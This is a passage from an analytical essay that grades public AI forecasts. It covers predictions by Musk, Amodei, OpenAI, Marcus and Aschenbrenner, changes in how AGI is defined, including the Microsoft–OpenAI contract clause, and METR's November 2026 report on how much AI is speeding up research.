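| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | 2025 | AGIRecord |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Morris |
| May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Gizmodo |
| Late 2025 | AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026 | 2026 or 2027 | Gizmodo |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, possibly that year and no later than the next | End of 2027 at the latest | Lokmat Times |
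| August 2026 | AI able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Marcus |
| September 2026 | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | Mehta |

Musk's AGI forecasts have produced only one failure so far, although Electrek (2026) writes that his claims about AI breakthroughs have been wrong "every single time". The first three forecasts in the table all fell due in 2025 and were wrong for the same reason, that AGI had not arrived, so they count as one failure. The later ones had not expired by early December 2026.

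After his forecast for 2025 failed, he postponed it by one or two years at Davos in January 2026. Electrek also quotes him as saying early that year that "we have entered the Singularity", a term for the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to foresee. That statement can't be checked, though it sounds like a claim of success. By September he was allowing for 2028, later than the limit he had set at Davos.

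Marcus writes that all Musk did was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027", but Musk also changed what he was predicting. The August forecast leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires superhuman performance at every digital task, which is arguably harder than being smarter than any one person. An AI could therefore meet one forecast and not the other.

In April 2024 Musk put AGI about 20 months away, and in August 2026 he put it 16 months away. Such forecasts can be consistent, even though a wait that hardly shrinks makes them look impossible to disprove. Someone who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving in any 20-month period will always give a median of 20 months. On that view, there was about a 38% chance that the 28 months between the two forecasts would pass without AGI, so the miss alone is weak evidence against him. The stronger criticism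 is that he hasn't given a reason for the rate or said what he learned from 2025. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on both forecasts and got no reply either time.

### Amodei's 90% and Anthropic's window

According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The first forecast therefore fell due by 10 September 2025 and the second on 10 March 2026. The "70 or 80 percent" confidence he gave that evening was for a separate forecast about AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners.

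Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The interviewer had asked about jobs, and he was describing programming as an occupation, so most listeners would have taken him to mean code in general. The forecast clearly failed on that reading. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 30% of new code at Google and around 20% to 30% at Microsoft. Lenz, a fact-checking site, puts AI-authored code at 22% to 29% of output and warns that a popular figure of 41% counts every line that AI "touched".

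The alternative is to count only Anthropic's own code. Intelligibberish reports that Amodei later clarified that 70% to 80% of the code at Anthropic was AI-assisted, though it doesn't quote him. If the report is accurate, he changed the prediction's meaning by replacing the whole profession with one company, and code written by AI with code written with its help. Even then the figure fell short of 90%. If the share later passed 90% somewhere, he would deserve credit for the direction but not for the date, which was the bold part of the prediction.

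The transcript supports his critics' charge about the percentage, but they have also overstated what he said about jobs. Intelligibberish counts it against him that engineers did not become obsolete, but in the same answer he said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions, and that AI would make them more productive in the meantime. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually but gave no date.

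Anthropic's forecast to the US government, also from March 2025, is still open. The company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations that month, its chief executive, Amodei, gave a later range that starts about when the company's ends. He said AI able to do "anything you can do on a computer" was two, three or maybe four years away, which means between March 2027 and March 2029.

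If no such system exists by spring 2027, a fair grader would mark the earlier date, which the government received, as a miss. Anthropic could still quote Amodei's range and say the forecast has two years to run. That would be reasonable as an account of what he believed, since he had also said that progress might stop and that people might spend ten years laughing at him. "Early 2027" also has no exact end, so people could argue for a few months about whether that date was met.

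### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI also published some of those measurements, which gives outsiders more to examine than most claims of success do.

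OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks while a person directs it, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. Much of its evidence is about how heavily researchers use AI agents:

- By mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation.
- The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay.
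- Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown.

Agents can be used heavily and still waste a lot of effort, so the success figures matter more. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and the success rate generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks get harder, so people presumably step in more often on tasks that take days. The definition allows for this because it includes the phrase "under human direction" and sets no limit on how much direction.

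Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the target, defined it, measured the result and then graded itself. Fortune (2026) reported the result with the qualifier "according to its own metrics". Self-grading would worry us less if OpenAI had published a precise test in October 2025. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) had described a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. The September definition mentions neither autonomy nor discoveries. Either the goal became easier or the earlier description, which came from a journalist rather than OpenAI, overstated it. The September definition does fit the word "intern", since interns normally work under direction.

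A goal also differs from a forecast because the company can work towards it, and AI Productivity says that OpenAI had reorganised its research around this one. Meeting it is evidence that OpenAI can plan its own work, but weaker evidence that its leaders can predict AI progress in general. The same difficulty will arise in March 2028. OpenAI now describes the automated researcher as able to work "under human supervision", whereas AI Productivity had expected full autonomy. The company could prevent a second argument by publishing a set of research tasks, the number of interventions it will allow, and the name of an outside judge.

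### Marcus's predictions and his grades

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus made seventeen predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. Before GPT-5 came out that August, he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that all 25 seemed to be on track. Near the end of the year, he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct but gave no count for the other eight.

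The eight predictions he left out included some of the riskier ones. For example, he had said with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's reached $500 billion that October. Medium-confidence predictions should fail more often than high-confidence ones, so a few misses would not have counted against him. Leaving them out made it impossible to check whether his three levels of confidence matched how often his predictions came true.

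Marcus's score of sixteen out of seventeen is weaker evidence for his view of AI than it sounds, because optimists expected many of the same outcomes. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that language models would still hallucinate (state false things as fact), and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. If Marcus gave each of sixteen such predictions a 99% chance and a typical optimist gave each 95%, each success would favour his view by 99 to 95, or about 1.04 to 1, and all sixteen together would favour it by about 1.9 to 1. This assumes the predictions are independent, but they aren't, since he listed unreliable models, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" as three separate entries.

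Marcus also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025. If he gave this a 98% chance and someone who believed Musk gave it 40%, this one success favours Marcus over Musk by nearly 2.5 to 1, more than the other sixteen combined. It hardly favours him over the AI 2027 team, who also put most of their probability after 2025.

Marcus was more forthcoming in his review of 2024. He judged his seven core predictions for that year "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced that December. On other predictions, he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", had overstated how disillusioned people would become with AI, and had feared more damage from AI misinformation than there had been so far. He made these concessions in the same post as his new predictions, where readers would see them.

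A critic whom Marcus had invited to review his seven core predictions gave him 3.25 out of 7, and thought a generous grader might give him 4 or 5. They disagreed most about the prediction "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". The critic thought reasoning models were the biggest advance in years. Marcus answered that he had chosen GPT-5 as his yardstick when many people thought it was imminent, and that it hadn't appeared. They were judging different parts of the prediction. "No massive advance" was wrong if reasoning models count as one, but the part in parentheses came true.

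They similarly disagreed about the meaning of "modest lasting corporate adoption". The critic took this to mean that adoption would be modest, and thought companies were adopting AI about as fast as they had ever adopted anything. Marcus replied that trying a product is not the same as adopting it. After one year, it was only possible to judge whether adoption had been modest, since nobody yet knew whether it would last.

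The largest audit of Marcus's record, by davegoldblatt in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, covered 2,218 claims from 474 posts. Two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, scored the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, with no human check. Marcus did best on specific, technical criticisms of AI systems. In a discussion on frontpage, which mirrors the forum Hacker News, davegoldblatt conceded that using a language model to score claims about language models was circular and invited readers to check the verdicts themselves.

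One commenter there suggested following chains of claims and giving less credit to a true statement when its author uses it to support a false one. This would be hard to do, but it would address the audit's main weakness. The audit gives a correct remark that some chatbot invents legal cases the same weight as a forecast that the industry will collapse, and Marcus has made far more claims like the first.

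Marcus's financial forecasts show that a prediction can be hard to grade even after its date has passed. In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that people would remember 2025 as "the year of the peak bubble", and added that valuations might rise before they fell. In November 2026 Marcus (2026) wrote that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". If it popped then, his date for the peak was early. He could still say that confidence began to fail in 2025, which he had also predicted. Readers could grade the forecast only if he had named an index and a level beforehand.

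Marcus is a careful grader compared with Zitron. Luu found Zitron's forecasts generally wrong in both result and reasoning. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue grew 22% the next year. He also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, and Gemini reached 750 million. The second miss is more damaging because someone who expresses that much certainty should almost never be wrong. Luu had ChatGPT pick the predictions to review, without favouring failures, and disclosed this.

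### LeCun and claims with no date

Yann LeCun's claim that nobody will reach human-level AI by scaling up language models alone has no deadline, so the second column of its five-part record is empty. No particular date can prove the claim right, though it could still be proved wrong at any time. That makes a claim that AI can't do something easier to prove wrong than a claim that AI will do it eventually.

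How easily a claim can be proven wrong depends on whether it names a task. Marcus used to publish lists of questions that OpenAI's early GPT models got wrong. Scott Alexander observed that later versions quickly fixed most of these flaws, and he expected the pattern to continue. Marcus granted that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Anyone could test the examples, and the results mostly matched Alexander's expectation. But Marcus cared about the underlying problem, and he could always find new examples to support his claim that it remained.

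LeCun's statement doesn't specify a task, and the word "just" exempts systems that rely on more than scale. That distinction is real in engineering. He would be using it to defend a commitment only if he refused to say in advance how much a system must add to scale to be exempt. A reader who wants to hold him to the claim should ask him that before asking for a date.

### Two longer scorecards

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. It has graded 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Its authors grade the forecasts themselves, never edit the original wording, and print a reason for each verdict.

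The authors gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is good. Many of the predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular acquisition falling through, so getting half of them right may be impressive. However, five of the ten predictions in the latest round were partial hits, compared with eight of the 59 in all earlier years. The authors may have come close more often, or they may have become more lenient in grading. Without partial credit, the latest round had only two hits.

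Most of the misses involved timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, but the authors kept their verdict on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Tetlock's experts usually asked for credit when they had the same kind of miss.

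Self-graded records can be far less honest than the State of AI Report's. Luu notes that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86% for a set of his predictions, but Luu checked the same set and found that 7% came true. The AI 2027 team's grading of its first year is closer to the State of AI Report's practice. In all these cases, readers can check the grades against the published wording of the predictions.

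Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" has had outside graders. One scorecard, published two years after the essay, gave eight of its main predictions the following verdicts as of mid-2026:

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates in knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, half of it (on a logarithmic scale) from better algorithms | On track |
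| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his projections |
| Open-source models fade and American companies keep a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government launches an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

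The grader tried to read each claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have, instead of choosing the interpretation easiest to defend afterwards. That reading decided the one "wrong" verdict. Openly available Chinese models were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, which is hard to describe as fading, though the best models were still proprietary. A commenter objected that this was a miss but not a clear one, since investors evidently thought the leading companies had something worth protecting. The grader agreed that the margin was not huge, and had already said that a gap of more than 18 months for two model generations in a row would reopen the verdict.

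The grader also did not count AI companies' revenue as a success, since it was well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year. The grader disclosed that Claude had helped substantially with the research and drafting, so an AI company's product helped assess an essay about how good such products would become, though a person took responsibility for the verdicts.

### Near-term scores and the larger thesis

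All three of Aschenbrenner's successful predictions concern spending, computing power and test performance, and his thesis is that these will produce automated researchers and then an intelligence explosion. The successes support the thesis less than a failure would have damaged it. Suppose the chance of rapid growth in computing power was 95% if he was right about 2027 and 70% if he was wrong, since companies might well overspend on a technology that disappoints. Seeing the growth then multiplies the odds that he is right by about 1.4, whereas a lack of growth would have divided them by 6.

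Aschenbrenner's wrong prediction about open-source models bears on a different part of the essay. He wanted American laboratories to lock down their algorithms and models so that rivals couldn't copy them. If rivals can build or copy something nearly as good within months, secrecy protects a lead for less time than he assumed, and the case for racing to a lasting advantage is weaker. None of this makes AGI by 2027 less likely. Adding up the verdicts, three to one in his favour, hides the fact that the wrong prediction concerns a different argument from the other three.

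Most scorecards are dominated by easy questions because graders can settle them. Marcus's record has the same limitation as Aschenbrenner's, though the two hold opposing views. The hallucinations Marcus predicted for 2025 are about as compatible with AGI in 2029 as the heavy investment Aschenbrenner predicted is with a long plateau. At the end of 2024, Marcus agreed to a harder test, a bet with the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten demanding tasks, with a deadline at the end of 2027. Ordinary people could do some of the tasks, but only exceptional people could do the others. Marcus had also predicted that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025, and he reported that none had.

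Several of the larger forecasts can be checked at the same time as that bet. Musk expects superhuman AI in everything digital by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner found it plausible that AI would be doing AI researchers' work by then, and Marcus has said there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. All three could claim to be right, because an AI that does a researcher's work may not meet Marcus's definition of AGI.

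## Changes in what counts as AGI

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI first meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most researchers dropped the physical tasks. More recently, many have required only that a machine do most of the "economically valuable" tasks that people do at a computer. Each change made AGI easier to reach. A forecaster who predicted AGI in the first sense and claims success in the last did not observe the event they predicted.

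### Criteria for a fair change

Changing a definition isn't wrong in itself, because the old one may have described badly what people cared about. A change is fair if it meets four conditions:

- The strategist announces it, so that readers don't have to discover it by comparing documents.
- The strategist makes it before anyone knows the result.
- A fault in the old definition explains it, and would have been a fault whichever way the result went.
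- The strategist restates the old forecast under both definitions.

The second condition takes some judgement because AI results usually come in gradually. Someone who has seen a model do well on most of the tasks in her definition of AGI already knows much of the result.

The fourth helps readers most, because it separates a change of mind from a change of subject. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028:

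| | Strict definition | Easier definition |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2025 | 30% | 55% |
| Forecast in 2026 | 35% | 60% |

If she published only the 30% in 2025 and only the 60% in 2026, her confidence would seem to have doubled. With all four numbers, readers can see that evidence raised her estimate by 5 percentage points and the new definition raised it by the other 25.

Lawyers and financiers have long had to define in advance what will count as an event. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money when a disaster strikes. These bonds have moved towards triggers such as wind speed at a particular place, which are harder to dispute than a government's decision to declare an emergency. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract that depended on identifying AGI, although nobody has a comparable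 measure for it.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract used almost the same words, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which covered the contract's release during the court battle between Musk and Altman. The definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", or who decides.

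In December 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported a second test for AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to a definition much like the charter's.

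Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, which is a good reason to use it in a contract, but it is a poor measure of AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from AI that falls well short of the charter's definition, and a company that met the definition might earn little if its rivals sold something similar. The test also suited Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI now had one definition of AGI for its mission and a stricter one for its main investor. The public learned of the second from a leak, so the change fails the first condition.

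In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that the companies would share revenue until the panel verified one. This was an improvement, since OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of a claim that affected its own payments. But *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

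The arrangement ended after six months, when OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. A day earlier, Altman (2026) had set out OpenAI's aims in *Our principles*, which never defines AGI and mentions it twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's operating principles change. That promise doesn't strictly cover definitions, but readers could reasonably expect the same openness about the central word in OpenAI's mission.

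Ending the clause removed a financial reason to argue about the meaning of "AGI". It also removed the only known arrangement that would have required outsiders to check a claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A little over four months later, the company's president came close to making that claim.

### From "not a super useful term" to "the AGI era"

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). That August, just before the release of GPT-5, he told reporters that the model did not quite reach AGI, according to Windows Central. Soon afterwards he said on CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". His reason, according to the CNBC story reposted by Newsio (2025), was that companies and individuals define it differently.

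Altman was already questioning the term AGI before GPT-5 came out, so his doubts predate the disappointing reception that Goldman connects with his change of tone, although the timing of that change does suggest he gave up the word because the product fell short of it. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him as saying at a conference before the release that what AGI is mostly doesn't matter, and that even the same person will often define it differently. These doubts are harder to reconcile with his statement in January, since anyone confident of knowing how to build something should be able to say what it is.

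By December, Altman was saying in an interview that AGI had gone "whooshing by" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*). Windows Central reports that he also admitted that AGI had never had a proper definition, and proposed a test for superintelligence. He seems to have predicted that AGI would pass this way, though the remark sounds like an excuse for a milestone nobody noticed. A year earlier, in its coverage of the $100 billion test, Windows Central reported that he expected AGI to whoosh past with surprisingly little effect on society.

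He deserves some credit for consistency, but a prediction that AGI will pass without much effect is almost impossible to score unless someone defines AGI first. Taken literally, his remarks in August and December 2025 imply that AGI arrived between those months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later suggested a different date. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, that "it might be about this model", and that users could decide for themselves (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

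Brockman acknowledged one revision. He had expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now said that it had come in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026). That is a reasonable lesson to draw from experience, but if AGI arrives gradually, a claim that it is here needs a threshold even more. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a briefing in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

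The charter does supply a threshold of sorts, and OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which measures how well AI does economically valuable work, bears on it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left GDPval out. A good score would not have settled whether Astra met the threshold, since a benchmark covers only a sample of jobs, but it would have been more relevant than most of the results OpenAI did publish. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different standard, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

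### Amodei's term and Hassabis's standard

Amodei avoids part of this problem by using the term "powerful AI" instead of "AGI". He defines it as a system as intelligent as a Nobel Prize winner that can do anything a person can do on a computer. Defining a new term is more honest than quietly changing the meaning of an old one, but other people still treat the new term as a synonym for AGI. Goldman includes Amodei's forecast for powerful AI in a list of excited talk about AGI, though he notes in the same sentence that Amodei dislikes the term "AGI".

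Hassabis still uses the term AGI but sets a higher standard for it. He has said that an AGI should have all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity to come up with new scientific theories. This is close to the definition that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with him, helped popularise in the early 2000s. Goldman quotes Legg's definition as the ability to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". A system that outperformed people at most paid work would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but could still lack an ability that Hassabis requires.

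It helps to check several definitions of AGI at once. Todd, a writer on careers and AI, did this in *Do we already have AGI?*, comparing the models of early 2026 with the most prominent definitions, and concluded that they were not AGI. The models were superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all people at others. Under a standard like Hassabis's, those weaknesses are enough to rule out AGI. But strict standards also make it easy to defend a later date, because a critic can nearly always find one more thing that a machine does badly.

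### Huang's declaration and Marcus's reply

On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition.

Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI". He based that claim on a test proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman, whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company. Few researchers accept that test, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* On an earnings call shortly before the September post, Huang called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. If AGI was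 achieved by March, it can't have arrived in September unless the meaning of the term changed, and Huang didn't offer a new definition.

ARC Prize, the foundation whose test produced one of Astra's most impressive results, was more careful and said it was not claiming AGI. The test, ARC-AGI-3, gives an AI unfamiliar games to work out. Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that OpenAI had built, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard software.

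Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Fortune (2026) adds that he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. The complaint is right even without the question about money, because no test could show that a claim with no definition is false.

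Forrester, a research firm, then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts himself. It argued that he had helped to write a definition of AGI but shifted the debate to the ten requirements in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like superintelligence. The bet does set a much higher standard than the definition, which Marcus and a large group of other researchers published in October 2025. The definition requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Well-educated adults can do some of the tasks in the bet, such as following the plot of a new film, but hardly any of them could write a book of Pulitzer Prize quality or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

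The dates show that Marcus did not raise his standard for AGI because a model was about to meet it, which would be the more serious charge. He made the bet with Brundage at the end of 2024, and they took its criteria from two essays Marcus had written earlier. The harder list is therefore older than the easier definition, and much older than Astra. Both standards were public, and if Forrester describes the exchange fairly, Marcus chose the harder one. He could answer the criticism by grading Astra against both. If Astra matched a well-educated adult but failed the bet's criteria, he would owe Huang a partial concession and could still expect to win the bet.

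Marcus does have reasons for discounting Astra's scores. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay from before the launch, he argued that good results, even on many benchmarks, aren't enough to show general intelligence. A general intelligence would do well on them, but so might a system that lacked flexibility, generality and reliability. He also cited evidence that only a minority of firms get economically meaningful returns from AI. This is weaker support, because Narayanan and Kapoor would expect even excellent AI to bring low returns for some years while organisations learn to use it.

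In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction to Astra from his newsletter. Marcus called it "pretty impressive" and said that by several accounts it was a genuine advance, but that he needed to see more. He also found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra built symbolic models of the world, as he had urged AI developers to do for nearly a decade. He can consistently say that Astra confirms his theory and still isn't AGI, but this position lets him claim to be right whatever happens next. That is a good reason to ask him how reliable a system would have to be before he would call it AGI.

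Forrester did better than either man on timing because it published its criteria in August 2025, before it assessed Astra. The criteria describe four stages and predict that the first, "competent AGI", will arrive between 2026 and 2030. Forrester judged that Astra just qualified. But that stage covers AI that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would not call general. Writing a definition down early prevents later tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the definition is good. Forrester also wrote that the stage had come a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible, although its own predicted range started in 2026.

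### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project still defines AGI the same way, but it has changed its headline milestone from the superhuman coder (SC) to the Automated Coder (AC) and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

An AC is slightly easier than an SC and should therefore come slightly sooner, so the first switch could have hidden a delay. It can't have hidden much, because the new model's dates were still years later than the old one's. Comparing dates for the same milestone would have made the delay a little larger. The team also said openly that the SC was the stronger milestone.

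The second switch went the other way, from automating coding to automating all of research, which is harder. A forecaster who wanted to make a date safer would not attach it to a harder task. Kokotajlo had published a date for SAR in August, so readers could compare his old and new views directly. Anyone who followed only the headlines would have had more trouble seeing that he had made a large change, because going from automated coding in November 2027 to automated research during 2027 looks like a small adjustment.

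A forecaster can also keep a definition but change how she estimates when it will be met. The team did this in August when it moved from time horizons towards coding uplift. Its objection to the old method was that nobody knew what time horizon an AC would need, which would have been a problem whether the results pointed to early or late dates. The team kept the old method as an option on its website so that anyone could see what difference the change made, as the fourth condition requires.

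### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The August update also made all the team's dates conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. The team thought this was more informative than trying to factor in the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

There is a good argument for making forecasts conditional on nobody slowing down. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. Her overall forecast is 48%. A government deciding whether to intervene needs the 60% and the 20% rather than the 48%, which already depends on a guess about what the government will decide. The condition also prevents a warning that persuaded people to slow down from being counted as a mistake on the forecaster's record.

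A missed date could now mean either that the forecast was wrong or that developers chose to slow down. Axios reported that OpenAI had already delayed Astra to do more safety testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace, according to The Next Web. If SAR hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, someone could cite such a delay and say that the forecast never applied.

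A forecaster might make ten predictions and give each a 60% chance of coming true if there is no slowdown. Four come true and six fail, which suggests she was overconfident. She then looks into the failures, attributes three to a slowdown and excludes them. Her record is now four out of seven, or 57%, and she seems almost perfectly calibrated. She may be right that a slowdown caused all three failures. But nobody looks for a slowdown after a success, so the condition removes only failures.

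Tetlock's experts did something similar when they blamed an unlikely outside shock. The AI Futures Project at least stated its exception before the important dates arrived, and it admitted that it had previously been unclear. But it didn't give a second set of dates that allowed for slowdowns, so readers can't tell how much of the move to earlier dates between April and August came from assuming no slowdowns.

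The exception would be much safer if the team listed in advance what counts as a slowdown, such as a law capping the computing power used in training or a public pause of at least three months by the leading company. The team could then void forecasts, including those that had come true, only when a listed event had happened.

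## Responses to METR's November 2026 report

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Within about three weeks, people with very different commitments had said how far it changed their minds. Their reactions are easier to compare than most revisions because they were all responding to the same public text.

The responses were not independent of one another. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In her response, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped her with the modelling, and one of her critics used Greenblatt's model to argue against her. Agreement among these people is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent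 respondents would be.

### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free for the work.

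The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. It included models that Anthropic never released. This mattered because, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of the public models alone could fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change of pace.

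| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval in the first row understates the total uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range in the second row, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

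METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace was 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is roughly 0.7. AI alone would therefore bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure the AI 2027 team used for its new dates. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa notes that the METR team was not unanimous even about the doubling itself.

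Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR wrote that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

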